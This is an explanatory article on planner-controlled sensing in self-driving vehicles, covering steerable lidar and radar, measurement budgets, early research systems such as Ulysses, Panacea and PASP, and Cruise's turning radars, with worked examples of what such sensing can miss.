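# Planner-controlled sensing in self-driving vehicles, and what it can cause them to miss

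## How a self-driving car senses its surroundings, and how the planner can direct its sensors

In planner-controlled sensing, the software that plans a self-driving vehicle's movements also directs its sensors. It may control where a sensor points, how densely it measures, or which part of the incoming data the onboard computer analyses. More commonly, the sensors cover the surroundings in a fixed pattern, many times a second, whatever the vehicle is about to do. Engineers depart from that pattern because measurements and computing time are limited, and a car about to turn left benefits more from detail on the left. But a system that measures mostly where it predicts objects will be may miss unexpected ones.

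### From sensors to planner

Most self-driving cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records colour and brightness, which lets the car tell a red light from a green one, but it needs light and does not measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to measure the distance to whatever each pulse hits. Each echo gives one point, and thousands of points form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. Lidar works in the dark and picks out fine detail, but rain, fog and snow degrade it. Radar uses radio waves, which have a longer wavelength than laser light, so it works in bad weather but blurs small objects. It also measures speed directly, because the echo from an approaching object returns at a slightly higher frequency (the Doppler effect).

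The robotaxi company Waymo says its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with views that overlap all round the car at distances up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). In its announcement of driverless service with that system, Waymo (2026) described lidar and radar as the backup when something limits a camera's view.

The measurements then pass through a chain of programs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical form of this chain. Perception turns the raw measurements into a list of objects and free space. A tracker links the detections of each object over time into a track, which records the object's estimated position and velocity. Prediction extends the tracks several seconds into the future. The planner uses those forecasts to choose the vehicle's path and speed, typically about ten times a second, and a control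 program converts the choice into steering, throttle and braking.

The planner works from an internal map, the vehicle's current estimate of what is around it, made up of tracked objects, free space and areas marked unknown. (The documentation of Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses the term "local world representation" in *Autonomous driving stack architecture*.) The planner has no other information about the street. If a cyclist is missing from the internal map, the planner will choose a path as though the cyclist were not there.

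Information in this chain flows one way. In the diagram in Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, which still describes that project's default software, sensing feeds perception, perception feeds planning, and planning feeds control, with no arrow from planning back to sensing. Errors pass down the chain in the same direction. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, a small perception error that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. But the error does not affect the next measurement. A tenth of a second later, the camera delivers a new image of the same light, and the perception software classifies it again.

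Not every current system has separate programs of this kind. Nebot and Berrio Perez trace the industry's move to end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving commands. Tesla's driver-assistance software has worked that way since version 12 in 2024. Such a network could in principle output a command to point a sensor along with its steering command, but the idea of a planner directing a sensor comes from the modular design, which has a distinct planner.

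### The return path

Planner-controlled sensing adds a feedback step. After each round of planning, the planner sends a command to the sensors or to the programs that read them, and the next measurements depend on that command.

In planner-driven sensing, the command follows the vehicle's intended manoeuvre or route. If the car is going to turn left, the sensor measures more on the left, whether or not anything is known to be there. In track-driven sensing, the command follows the forecast positions of objects that the system has already detected. Tom Driscoll, founder of the radar company Echodyne, gave examples of both when he described his steerable radar to IEEE Spectrum. On an open road, its beams might track the cars ahead, which is track-driven sensing. At a T-intersection, it might spend more time on the road to the left, as a human driver would, which is planner-driven because it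 depends on where the car is going. Most of the published measurements concern track-driven sensing and do not necessarily apply to planner-driven sensing.

A left turn across oncoming traffic shows the whole loop. The route includes the turn, and the planner computes a path that will take five seconds to clear the opposite lane. Oncoming traffic moves at about 15 metres a second, so any vehicle within the nearest 75 metres of that lane could reach the crossing point in time to hit the car. The planner commands the sensor to measure that stretch more densely and more often. The sensor's controller reschedules its measurements, taking some away from other directions. Perception finds a motorcycle in the new data. The tracker opens a track and uses a few more measurements to determine the motorcycle's speed. The prediction system estimates that it will reach the crossing point in three seconds,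 so the planner drops the turn and waits. The next command will differ because the plan has changed and the internal map now contains a motorcycle. It may request more measurements of the motorcycle or of the gap behind it.

According to Echodyne's launch announcement, the company's radar can raise its frame rate for this same manoeuvre, an unprotected left turn, or zoom in on the approach to a tunnel, using the detailed maps and other sensor data in the driving software.

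The lidar maker AEye describes a detection-driven version in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In its example, a ball rolls into a residential street and a single lidar pulse hits it. That detection directs the camera to the spot and triggers a rapid burst of further pulses, enough to classify the object as a ball. Because children run after balls, the software then schedules a second burst along the path behind it, where a child may appear. The weak point of this loop is that it doesn't start until a pulse hits the ball. AEye offers the example as an illustration and gives no test results.

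### What a command can change

The simplest setting is where the sensor points. Some designs turn the whole sensor, as the robotaxi company Cruise did with radars that swung towards the next manoeuvre. Others leave the sensor fixed and steer only the beam. A closely related setting is the field of view, the range of angles the sensor covers. Narrowing it gives more detail on what remains inside, but the sensor stops detecting anything that moves out of it.

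Steering a beam electronically opens up finer settings. Lumotive, a company in Redmond, Washington, makes a chip that redirects laser light with no moving parts. Its head of product, Apurva Jain, explains the device in Laser Focus World's *Programmable optics turn sensors into perception platforms for LiDAR*, which is a maker's account and reads like one, but is specific about the controls. A mirror on a motor has to sweep through every angle between two targets. Lumotive's beam can jump from one to the other and skip what lies between. Software then sets three things for each part of the view:

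- Beam width is how much of the scene the laser lights up at once. A narrow beam puts its energy on few receiver pixels and so reaches further, while a wide one covers several rows of pixels together and finishes the scan sooner.
- Dwell time is how long the beam stays at one angle.
- Scan frequency is how often the beam comes back to a region.

Jain gives the example of a sensor on the side of a vehicle, which could scan the nearby ground for kerbs quickly and at short range, reserve long-range measurements for the horizon, and scan overhead structures in a third way. Software can thus extend the sensor's range by using more time and energy.

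AEye calls the third of these settings revisit rate. *Rethinking the Four “Rs” of LiDAR*, a company white paper (LaCorte, Dussan and colleagues, 2021), explains why it matters. A conventional lidar scans each point ten times a second. Two cars approaching each other at 100 kilometres an hour each get 5.5 metres closer between scans. AEye's lidar can fire a second pulse at the same object after 30 microseconds to confirm that the first echo was real. Thirty microseconds is too short to measure speed, because the oncoming car has moved less than two millimetres and lidar measures distance only to within a few centimetres. The sensor has to wait some milliseconds longer to measure speed, but this is still far quicker than waiting for a full scan.

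The white paper also distinguishes three kinds of region of interest, meaning a part of the surroundings chosen for denser measurement. A fixed region stays the same while the vehicle is driving; an engineer might set one over the road surface and both kerbs. A triggered region appears when a condition holds, for example when the navigation system reports an intersection ahead. A dynamic region follows a detected object as it moves. In the terms used above, a navigation trigger is planner-driven, a dynamic region is track-driven, and a fixed region involves no command. LaCorte and colleagues state that "motion planning modules" can customise what the lidar collects while the vehicle is driving.

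Radar can do most of this too. Echodyne's beam comes from a flat array of metamaterial, an engineered material whose effect on radio waves changes with an electrical signal. The car's computer can sweep the beam across a wide view to search for large obstacles, or hold it on a small area to identify something. Driscoll described the task to IEEE Spectrum as dividing limited radar resources among horizontal angle, vertical angle, distance and Doppler speed. He claimed a tenfold gain in long-range sensitivity over existing car radars, which is the seller's own figure. The product has not become standard equipment on robotaxis. *Echodyne To Expand Radar Making in Washington State*, published by Vision Systems Design, lists the company's markets as security and defence, such as border surveillance.

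A command may also change only which data the computer processes, without affecting the sensor.

### The measurement budget

No sensor can measure everywhere at once with unlimited detail. Light takes two microseconds to reach an object 300 metres away and return, so a single laser beam that waits for each echo can take at most 500,000 measurements a second at that range. Manufacturers get past this limit by measuring in many directions in parallel, which takes more power and money. Each scan still has a measurement budget, which is its limited supply of laser shots, power or processing time, and a shot fired in one direction is not available for another. AEye based its early pitch on managing this budget. Futurism's *A New Sensor Gives Driverless Cars a Human-Like View of the World* reported that a single AEye sensor could trade resolution, revisit rate and range against one another at any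 moment.

Pittaluga, Tasneem and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a MEMS-based Adaptive LIDAR*, describe a research prototype that steered one laser beam with a mirror 3.6 millimetres across. (MEMS stands for micro-electro-mechanical system, a tiny mechanism that a voltage can move.) They meant it for small platforms such as drones, not for cars. Its laser unit was rated for 1,600 depth measurements a second at 100 metres, a budget small enough to work through by hand. Losses in the optics limited the finished prototype's range to 3 metres, and it had a field of view of about 25 degrees.

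But suppose the optics had reached the full 100 metres. At ten scans a second, each scan has 160 shots. Assume the view is 25 degrees square and a pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall is standing 100 metres away. The table compares an even scan with one that aims three quarters of its shots at a region of interest five degrees square, which is 4% of the view.

| | Shots per scan | Angle between shots | Gap at 100 m | Average shots on the pedestrian per scan |
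|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even scan | 160 | 2.0° | 3.5 m | 0.07 |
| Steered scan, inside the region | 120 | 0.5° | 0.8 m | 1.3 |
| Steered scan, everywhere else | 40 | 3.9° | 6.8 m | 0.02 |

An even scan hits the pedestrian on average once in 14 scans, wherever the pedestrian stands. Steering the shots toward regions of interest raises this to at least one hit in a typical scan if the pedestrian is inside a region. Elsewhere, the average falls to about one hit in 54 scans, and the gaps between shots are wider than the length of a car. The sparse measurement that continues outside the regions of interest is called the background scan, and in this example it is nearly useless. Leaving half the shots outside would make the background scan twice as dense and the scan inside the region a third less dense.

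Pittaluga and colleagues measured the benefit on their real device. At 30 frames a second it had only 28 shots per frame, and a neural network used a camera image to help fill in the depths between them. Concentrating the shots in a region of interest cut the average relative error in depth from 15.7% to 13.4%. They computed both figures only inside the region, so the comparison leaves out any loss of accuracy in the rest of the scene. In another demonstration, a motion detector running on the camera image chose where to aim the shots, and the lidar ran at between 9 and 24 frames a second, compared with 6 for a dense scan of the whole view. This demonstration did not involve a planner or a tracker.

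Car lidars have since far exceeded those numbers. One current model from Hesai, a large Chinese maker, takes 1,536,000 measurements a second. At ten scans a second, each scan is a grid of 1,200 by 128 points across 120 degrees, and about 14 of those points would fall on the pedestrian at 100 metres without any steering. Hesai's top model measures 34 million points a second, while the company's *AT1440* page gives 750,000 as the figure for mainstream long-range lidars. RoboSense (2026) announced a lidar chip with a resolution of 2,160 by 1,900 points and a range of 600 metres, due to enter mass production the same year.

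This weakens the case for steering at short and medium distances, where a fixed scan is now dense enough for most purposes. Steering can still help farther away because points spread out with distance, so the pedestrian who gets 14 points at 100 metres gets three or four at 200. It can also help with cheaper sensors, which produce fewer points, and with the computing load, since a computer receiving 34 million lidar points a second has to handle each scan before the next one arrives.

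Lidars that can be steered by software have become common. AEye says its current lidar, Apollo, has scan patterns set in software, captures up to 6.4 million points a second and detects objects up to a kilometre away. According to The Robot Report, users can change the scanning pattern and resolution of Hesai's solid-state lidar through software, and solid-state units now sell for $400 to $500. Lumotive (2026) announced a design, built on its own chip, that can cover 180 degrees at 30 full frames a second with a range of up to 50 metres, or refresh selected regions up to 900 times a second. It is intended for outdoor robots, safety equipment and roadside infrastructure. A car with a steerable lidar does not necessarily have a planner that directs it, because the manufacturer can set the scan pattern once in the factory and leave it unchanged.

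### Data that never existed and data that nobody used

Steered sensing changes what the sensor measures. With selective processing, the sensor still measures everything, but software analyses only part of the result, or analyses part of it at lower resolution. Descriptions of "attention" in self-driving systems often treat the two as the same thing because both can save effort and both can cause the vehicle to miss a pedestrian.

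*Active Visual Perception*, a review by Li, Guo and colleagues published in October 2026, defines sensing as active when the system's choices change what it obtains from the environment. Selecting regions of an image that the camera has already taken is not active sensing, because it changes only the internal processing. Li, Guo and colleagues point out that better software can improve the reading of existing data but cannot fully make up for evidence that the system never acquired.

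This difference affects safety in practice. Suppose a lidar concentrates its pulses on the left and a child steps out on the right, between two widely spaced pulses. Neither a second program running as a check nor an investigator reading the logs later would find any trace of the child, because none was recorded. With selective processing, the child is in the camera image or the point cloud, but the main software has skipped that part. A simpler program could check the complete data as a safeguard, the system could return to the skipped part if something else raised an alarm, and engineers could later measure how often the selection left out something that mattered.

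The boundary is less clear when the selection happens inside the sensor. AEye describes processing each sensor's data at the edge of the network and sending only the most relevant part to the central computer. The sensor did take the discarded measurements, but unless it stores them, the rest of the car has no more access to them than if the laser had never fired.

### What the loop can miss

In a one-way chain, the internal map has no influence on the measurements. With a return path, the internal map determines where the sensors measure, which in turn affects what enters the map. The sensors take more shots at an object that already has a track. Those shots improve the track, so the next ones land more accurately. An object without a track has to wait for the background scan. It therefore has the lowest priority for the budget at its first sighting, when it has come into view but has no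 track yet.

Suppose that AEye's ball, which is 22 centimetres across, is 25 metres away, and that the background scan places its shots one degree apart. The shots are then 44 centimetres apart at the ball's distance, and each scan has about a one-in-five chance of hitting it. Every later step depends on that hit. LaCorte and colleagues write that the background scan ensures that the lidar misses no new objects. That can be true only if the scan is dense enough to hit the smallest object that matters at the greatest distance where it matters, and they do not give a density.

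Missing measurements are also easy to misread. If a part of the scene returns no echoes, it may be empty, or the sensor may hardly have measured it. If the internal map records that part as unknown, the planner can slow down or order more measurements there. If the software counts it as free space, nothing prompts the planner to do either. The misread traffic light could be corrected from a new image a tenth of a second later, but this error makes the measurements that would correct it less likely.

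Planner-driven and track-driven commands can miss different things. A track-driven command adds no measurements where there are no tracks, so it cannot find a new object by itself. A planner-driven command can, because it sends measurements down the left arm of the junction in case something unknown is coming. But it can miss whatever the plan makes seem irrelevant, such as a driver who runs a red light from the right while most measurements go to the left. Other sensors may cover for either failure. Driscoll expected a self-driving car to carry three to six of his radars alongside ordinary long-range radars, cameras and lidars. On a car like Waymo's, with overlapping views on every side, one steered sensor with a thin background scan need not leave any direction unwatched, but it might on a cheaper vehicle with a single forward lidar.

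Whether a particular design is dangerous can mostly be judged by asking what issues the command, what the command changes, and what measurements are still taken of the rest of the scene. The general worry alone is not enough to decide this. The answers for the devices described so far are below.

| Design | What issues the command | What it changes | What the rest of the scene gets |
|---|---|---|---|
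| MEMS-mirror prototype (Pittaluga and colleagues) | A motion detector in the camera image | Where the shots go | Sparser shots; error not reported |
| AEye's lidar (LaCorte and colleagues) | Perception, the planner or a navigation trigger | Shot density, revisit rate, range | A background scan of unstated density |
| Echodyne's radar (IEEE Spectrum) | The car's computer | Beam direction, time spent on each area | Other sensors; no figure for the radar itself |
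| Lumotive's lidar design (Lumotive) | Software chosen by the customer | Resolution, range and frame rate by region | No figure while a region runs at 900 Hz |

The last column has the least information, but it is the one relevant to detecting an unexpected pedestrian. Makers advertise how a sensor performs inside the region of interest, so a buyer who wanted to know how long a child outside it might go unmeasured would have to ask for the scan schedule or test the device.

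## Early vehicles that pointed their own sensors

Before software-steered lidars went on sale, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built three systems whose planners directed their sensing. Ulysses (1992) chose what to search for in simulated traffic, Panacea (1993) turned a camera mounted on a road vehicle, and PASP (2015) controlled a lidar on a helicopter.

Arora (2018), in *Safe Data Gathering in Physical Spaces*, traces the idea behind these vehicles to Abraham Wald's sequential hypothesis testing of 1945, in which a statistician decides after each observation whether to take another. By 1990 researchers had extended this kind of reasoning to sensors that move. In computer vision the idea became known as active vision. *Control Of Perceptual Attention In Robot Driving* (1995) describes it as using well-chosen sensor settings, narrow fields of view and fairly simple algorithms to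 extract specific information from a scene. This makes sense only if a task determines what information is worth extracting. Much of the early work dealt with gaze control and eye-hand coordination in robots, according to Reece (1992), in *Selective Perception for Robot Driving*. Two vehicles of the 1980s, Martin Marietta's ALV and Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, had perception software that accepted requests for a certain type of object in a certain area, but they mostly followed roads and so had few objects to choose between.

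### Panacea: aiming by the steering command

ALVINN was an early end-to-end neural network that steered Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles. It produced steering commands without first mapping the road. In the version Pomerleau describes, 30 output units covered the range from sharp left to sharp right.

ALVINN's camera originally faced in a fixed direction, and a fixed camera loses sight of the road on a sharp bend. On a bend of radius R, the centre of the road at a distance d is off to one side by an angle θ, where sin θ = d / 2R. Suppose the camera covers 20 degrees to either side and the network needs to see the road 10 metres ahead. On a gentle curve with a radius of 100 metres, the centre of the road is 3 degrees to one side. On a bend with a radius of 12 metres, it is 25 degrees to one side, which is outside the picture.

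A system that maps the road can point its camera along it. ALVINN had no such map, so *Panacea* (Sukthankar, Pomerleau and Thorpe, 1993) inferred the shape of the road from the steering command. ALVINN learned from camera images paired with the steering of a human driver who kept to the road. A command to follow a 12-metre arc to the left therefore implies that the road curves left at about that radius, and the formula above gives an angle for the camera. The system also has to allow for the camera's angle when it steers, because a road in the middle of the image means "straight ahead" only while the camera faces straight ahead.

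Sukthankar and colleagues tested Panacea on the Navlab II with a steerable camera. They report that Panacea significantly improved ALVINN's performance, particularly in sharp turns and when the vehicle had to respond quickly.

But a wrong steering command would also aim the camera wrongly. Suppose a shadow causes the network to steer right on the 12-metre left-hand bend. A fixed camera would still show the outer edge of a road four metres wide, and the network might correct its mistake from the next image. A camera that swung 25 degrees to the right would show none of the road at that distance. The network would then have to choose its next steering command and camera angle from an image with little or no road in it.

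Panacea aimed the camera only at the road. Steering improved in its tests, but that doesn't show whether a camera turned into a bend would miss a pedestrian on the other side.

### Ulysses: searching for what the next decision needs

Douglas Reece and his adviser Steven Shafer worked on driving decisions such as who has right of way at a junction. A steering command can't show this, although it may show where the road goes. Reece and Shafer (1993) objected that robot planners were typically designed as if perception could refresh the whole internal map whenever needed.

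Reece estimated what that would cost for a system that looked for every relevant traffic object within 150 metres, in all directions. Finding the smallest objects, such as painted lines, would take about 80 million pixels. His formula for the number of operations needed to interpret P pixels was roughly:

11,000 P + 1.1 P² + 0.000017 P³

The first term covers work on each pixel, such as finding colours and edges. The second covers grouping pixels and comparing features with one another, and the third covers matching those features to models of cars, signs and other objects. At 80 million pixels the third term is by far the largest, and the total is about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. Ten updates a second would take about 10²⁰ operations a second, but a fast computer of the time could manage only 10⁹. The third term grows with the cube of the number of pixels, so searching a tenth of the pixels would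 take only about a thousandth as many operations.

Reece's driving program, Ulysses, narrowed the search in three successive versions. Ulysses-1 used about a dozen search routines, most of which started from something the program had already found. Before a left turn, it located its own lane and traced it to the junction. From there it found the other roads, then searched along each lane for the nearest approaching car. It looked for signs along the edge of the road instead of across the whole image. These routines cut the estimated computation to about 10¹⁷ operations a second, although the program still repeated every relevant search ten times a second.

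Ulysses-2 skipped searches that could not change the car's next action. Until it had checked for an object, it assumed the worst case. Suppose the worst possible car ahead would require braking at 6 metres per second squared, the worst possible speed-limit sign 3, and the worst possible cross traffic at a distant junction 1. The program would look for the car first. If it found a stopped car that required braking at 5, it could end the search there, because neither a sign nor cross traffic could require harder braking. If the lane was clear, it would look for the sign next. Near junctions, where one constraint often determined the car's action, this reduced computation by a further factor of between a thousand and a million.

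Ulysses-3 added a memory that recorded when it last observed each fact about an object, and it calculated how much the object could have changed since then. A road sign stays where it is, for example, and a car waiting at a red light needs only an occasional check. This is the only part of the three systems that resembles track-driven sensing, but Ulysses-3 used its forecasts to decide which known objects it could safely skip.

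Reece and Shafer put the total reduction in computation at 9 to 12 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, excluding the bursts of searching when the situation changed. When Reece averaged in the bursts for the left-turn scenario, the reduction fell to a little over five orders of magnitude, and the average load was still more than 100,000 times what his "fast" computer could handle. The bursts also required as much computation as Ulysses-2, so the memory did not reduce the size of computer needed for the busiest moment. Reece suggested spreading the work over several cycles, with the car driving more slowly until the work was done.

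The saving also depends on the image-processing methods of 1992. In many modern neural networks, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so processing a tenth of the image would reduce it by about 90%. That is useful, but far less than a thousandfold reduction.

Ulysses drove only in PHAROS, a traffic simulator that Reece wrote. The five scenarios included a four-lane highway and a junction with traffic lights, but no pedestrians or cyclists. PHAROS returned the results of each search and added up the estimated computation. Reece assumed that the car had sensors facing in every direction, so he did not have to model the time needed to aim them. Ulysses is therefore an example of selective processing, and its results do not show how well a moving sensor would keep up.

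The worst-case rule made Ulysses slow down for things it hadn't checked, but only if its driving model included them. Reece pointed out that if the model included children running into the street, the car would have to drive very slowly past every parked car. Human drivers usually don't, and he thought a robot would have to accept similar risks to drive at similar speeds. It could weigh the effort of searching and the delay from driving slowly against the probability and harm of an accident, though he left open how much weight to give that harm. Ulysses in effect gave it infinite weight, but could still pass parked cars at normal speed because its model didn't include children running into the street.

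### PASP: securing the flight path first

In *PASP: Policy Based Approach for Sensor Planning*, Arora and Scherer (2015) moved from simulation to a full-size helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird. Its lidar nodded up and down to scan the space ahead, and PASP controlled the range and speed of the nod. It used the lidar first to keep the flight path safe, then used the remaining sensing capacity for the mission, which was to find out whether the landing zone was suitable.

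Arora's thesis explains how the system decided what was safe. Before the flight, a computer prepared a library of emergency manoeuvres for different speeds and positions. During the flight, the system considered the helicopter safe only if at least one of those manoeuvres lay entirely in space the lidar had measured and found empty. If the planned path led to a point with no such escape, the helicopter slowed down or carried out the last manoeuvre the system had confirmed.

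The same library aimed the lidar. The software found the upcoming points on the planned path that were not yet safe, and marked the landing zone and the space that emergency manoeuvres from those points would pass through. It then estimated how much new information the lidar could gather about the marked space in each direction, and set the upper and lower limits of the lidar's nodding motion to cover the directions where it could gather any.

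The policy took the nodding speed from a table that a computer had worked out in advance, by trying a range of speeds in a worst-case scenario. The helicopter was flying as fast as the sensing distance could safely allow, the lidar had 1.4 seconds to scan, and the obstacle was a wire 10 metres long and 7 centimetres thick. Arora chose a wire because a scan that could find one would also find trees and buildings. If m laser pulses hit the wire and each returns an echo with probability p, the chance of getting at least the n echoes needed for a detection is:

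P = Σ (from k = n to m) C(m, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k pulses out of m. For example, if p is 0.8 and detection requires two echoes, a third pulse on the wire raises the chance of detection from 64% to 90%. Slower nods did better in Arora's calculations because they spread the pulses more evenly.

Once the rest of the route was safe, the lidar concentrated on the landing zone, a circle 100 metres across. It could then also raise its rate from 29,000 to 83,000 points a second. Raising it earlier would have been dangerous, because the change switched the laser off for seven seconds and cut its maximum range from 1,400 metres to 650. After collecting enough points on the landing zone, the lidar went back to measuring the space the helicopter would need if it had to abandon the landing.

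With PASP, the helicopter could fly safely at 56 metres a second, its maximum operating speed. Arora gives a limit of 18 metres a second for a fixed nodding pattern. The emergency manoeuvres also contributed to the high speed, since the limit would have been about 40 metres a second if the helicopter had needed enough known space to stop.

Arora and Scherer's abstract says that PASP reduced the time needed to evaluate the landing zone "by 500%". A time cannot fall by more than 100%, and the abstract does not define the figure. The thesis gives the times as 112 seconds with the fixed pattern and under 20 seconds with PASP, which is a reduction of at least 82%, or an evaluation at least 5.6 times as fast. The "500%" probably refers to the increase in speed, since a sixfold speed-up is an increase of 500%.

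Arora lists 617 test runs of the sensor-planning and safety system on several helicopters over three project phases. All the helicopters carried a safety pilot, and on the Bell helicopters the pilot flew by following the computer's path on a display.

The safety guarantee applies only to static surroundings. In PASP's calculations, scanning space already mapped as known yields no new information, so the policy does not aim the lidar there again. That works for wires and hills, but another aircraft could enter the space after the lidar had cleared it. On a road the problem would arise much sooner, since a car moving at 15 metres a second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in less than a quarter of a second.

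### Action, task or safety first

If a car is waiting to turn left with its wheels straight, a camera aimed by the steering command, as in Panacea, would face straight ahead until the turn began, too late to check the road the car was about to enter. Ulysses would check for conflicting traffic before the car moved, because the right-of-way decision depends on that traffic. A car following PASP's order would first measure the space it needed for a safe escape, such as braking partway through the turn, and then use any spare measurements to look farther down the road.

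Suppose a cyclist rides into that escape space from the right. Panacea's camera would be turning left with the car, and Ulysses had no cyclists in its model. The safety-first system would measure the space to protect the car, without needing to predict a cyclist. But if it had already marked the space as empty, it would need something like Ulysses-3's time stamps to trigger another measurement. In traffic, those marks would have to expire within a fraction of a second, and the repeated checks would use up many of the measurements saved by steering the sensor.

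## Cruise: radars that turned towards the next manoeuvre

Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, used planner-driven sensing on city streets. Its self-driving cars had long-range radars mounted on motors, and the driving software turned them towards the traffic that mattered for the next manoeuvre. GM and Cruise also patented two broader schemes. One ranks the areas around a car and points sensors at the highest-ranked ones, and the other changes how densely lidar and radar scan each area. The patents contain no test results and don't show that Cruise ever used either scheme on the road.

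### The radars on the cars

General Motors' *2018 Self-Driving Safety Report* lists five lidars, 16 cameras and 21 radars on the Cruise AV, which was based on the electric Chevrolet Bolt. Some of the radars were "articulating radars", which could turn to detect moving vehicles at long range over a wide field of view. All About Circuits counts three of these in the car's mirrors, plus eight forward-facing radars and ten short-range ones, which matches GM's total. At the time, GM still had a trained driver at the wheel of every test car.

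According to GM's patent application for turning sensors, described below, a typical radar has a field of view of 10 to 15 degrees. Covering a 120-degree arc would take ten fixed radars with 12-degree views. One such radar on a motor can turn to any part of the arc, but it covers only a tenth of it at a time.

The most detailed account of how Cruise aimed the radars is *Cruise Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), an unofficial compilation that mixes Cruise's published material with some guesswork. According to this account, before an unprotected left turn, a fixed rule selected the oncoming lane. The software calculated that lane's direction from the road map and the car's position and heading, and corrected for small differences in how each radar was mounted. It then sent the angle to the motor, and a position sensor on the motor sent back the angle the radar had actually reached. The angle has to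 be precise because, at 200 metres, an error of one degree shifts a detected car's measured position sideways by 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane.

Unlike a fixed radar, one turned by a motor can also jam. If a radar stuck facing right while the software believed it was facing left, the software could map an empty road on the right as an empty road on the left. The compilation describes checks against this. When the car started up, it swung each radar through its full range and measured the resistance. While driving, it monitored the motor's current and temperature and checked for position sensor errors. After a minor fault, the car finished its ride and returned to the garage. After a severe one, it pulled over immediately.

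In January 2020 Cruise unveiled the Origin, a six-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel and a pivoting sensor unit at each corner of the roof. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, compared the units to an owl turning its head. The Robot Report describes the units he demonstrated as pairs of cameras. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *GM's Cruise Unveils Dedicated Self-Driving Vehicle Built for Upgradable Hardware*, the aiming algorithm used the vehicle's planned path and "redundant sensing". The planner therefore influenced where the units pointed, but the article does not explain how much, or what the other sensors contributed.

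Both vehicles used other sensors alongside the turning ones. General Motors said the Cruise AV's lidars, radars and cameras all covered the full circle around the vehicle at short and long range, with enough overlap to keep that coverage if one sensor failed. The Origin had a ring of fixed radars with a range of five to ten metres. Carl Jenkins, Cruise's vice-president of hardware, told Mobility Engineering Tech that at least two types of sensor always checked the vehicle's path at near, middle and long range.

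When a Cruise AV turned a radar towards oncoming traffic, it lost some long-range radar coverage in other directions, but its lidars and cameras still covered them. Pointing the radar the wrong way would probably have delayed a warning, and the delay would have mattered most in fog or heavy rain, when the car depended most on radar.

### Ranking the regions around the car

In August 2018 GM applied for a patent on a general method for choosing where turning sensors should point, and the US patent office granted it in July 2020. In the patent, *Controlling Articulating Sensors of an Autonomous Vehicle*, Branson, Lujan and Weinstein-Raun (2020) consider it impractical to have a sensor facing every region around a car. They propose ranking the regions by importance, with a different ranking for each manoeuvre, such as a left turn, a lane change or parking.

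A manoeuvre can have several phases, each with its own ranking. In a left turn, the first phase is signalling and creeping into the junction, the second begins as the car angles itself into the turn, and the third is the end of the turn, when the car is at right angles to its original direction. Separate rankings can also apply when something blocks a sensor's view.

The car's computer uses the ranking for the current phase to assign its sensors to regions. If it has more sensors than regions, it points the spare ones at high-ranked regions, in case one sensor's view becomes blocked. If it has fewer, it leaves the lowest-ranked regions unassigned. It repeats the assignment five to 20 times a second, about the same rate as planning.

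The first assignment can be "greedy", meaning that the computer covers the highest-ranked region first, then the next, until it runs out of sensors. Later ones can use a least-squares method. Branson and colleagues do not specify which quantities the computer squares, but the angle each sensor has to turn would be a natural choice. If one assignment turned two sensors by 10 and 50 degrees and another turned both by 30, the squares would add up to 2,600 and 1,800, so the computer would choose the second. This avoids the long swing, during which a sensor cannot properly watch either its old region or its new one.

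The ranking makes this a planner-driven system, but a detection can still change where the sensors point. If an oncoming vehicle blocks one sensor's view, the computer may raise the rank of another region and turn a second sensor towards that region. Unlike in track-driven sensing, detecting the vehicle triggers a search of a place where the car may not have detected any object.

Branson and colleagues suggest basing the rankings on what a human driver would pay attention to. Human drivers know a lot about where danger comes from, and engineers could check a ranking against that knowledge. But General Motors itself blamed human error for 94% of crashes. People see sharply in only one direction at a time, so they have to choose where to look, and they sometimes choose badly. A driver turning right into a busy street may watch for a gap in the traffic from the left and not notice a pedestrian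 stepping off the kerb on the right. A vehicle using a ranking copied from that driver would repeat the mistake every time.

### A left turn with two radars

Branson and colleagues illustrate their method with three sensors and five regions. A smaller version, with two turning radars and four regions, shows more clearly what goes uncovered. The car is driving on the right and wants to turn left at a green light, across oncoming traffic. The regions are:

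- the oncoming lanes, straight ahead
- the road on the left, where traffic has a red light
- the road on the right, where traffic also has a red light
- the gap beside any vehicle waiting opposite, where a car hidden behind it would come out

Suppose the ranking for the first phase follows the order of this list, so the first radar faces the oncoming lanes and the second faces the road on the left. A van arrives opposite, signals that it will also turn left, and blocks the first radar's view. A hidden car is now most likely to appear in the gap beside the van, so the gap moves up to second place in the ranking and the second radar turns towards it. The gap is clear and the self-driving car starts to turn. In the next phase, the first radar switches to the road on the right, because traffic from there would enter the lane the self-driving car is about to join.

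| Phase | First radar | Second radar | Regions with no turning radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creeping into the junction | Oncoming lanes | Road on the left | Road on the right, gap |
| Van blocks the view | Oncoming lanes (blocked) | Gap beside the van | Road on the left, road on the right |
| Turning | Road on the right | Gap beside the van | Road on the left, oncoming lanes |

The car handles the van well. If both radars had stayed on their first regions, neither would have covered the place where a hidden car was most likely to emerge. But the second radar never goes back to the road on the left. Suppose that just after it turns away, another car comes into range 75 metres down that road, travelling at 15 metres a second and about to run the red light. That car will reach the junction five seconds later, and neither turning radar will have measured it.

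Repeating the assignment 20 times a second doesn't help, because the ranking stays the same until the phase changes or something blocks a view. Branson and colleagues include no rule that raises a region's rank the longer it goes unmeasured. Ulysses-3, the 1992 driving program, recorded when it had last observed each fact. If the planner used a similar record for each region, it would eventually turn a radar back to the left.

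The rule for delaying the turn doesn't cover the gap either. If a sensor detects an object in the way, the car waits until the object leaves that sensor's field of view, and then completes the turn. A region that no sensor covers therefore cannot cause a delay. The earlier Ulysses programs, by contrast, assumed the worst about anything they hadn't checked.

Even in a region that has a sensor, an object that leaves the field of view may still be a hazard. A 12-degree view is 6.3 metres wide at a distance of 30 metres, so a motorcycle crossing it at 15 metres a second leaves it in 0.4 seconds, possibly by riding into the junction. A working system would need to keep the motorcycle's track in the internal map until another sensor picked it up.

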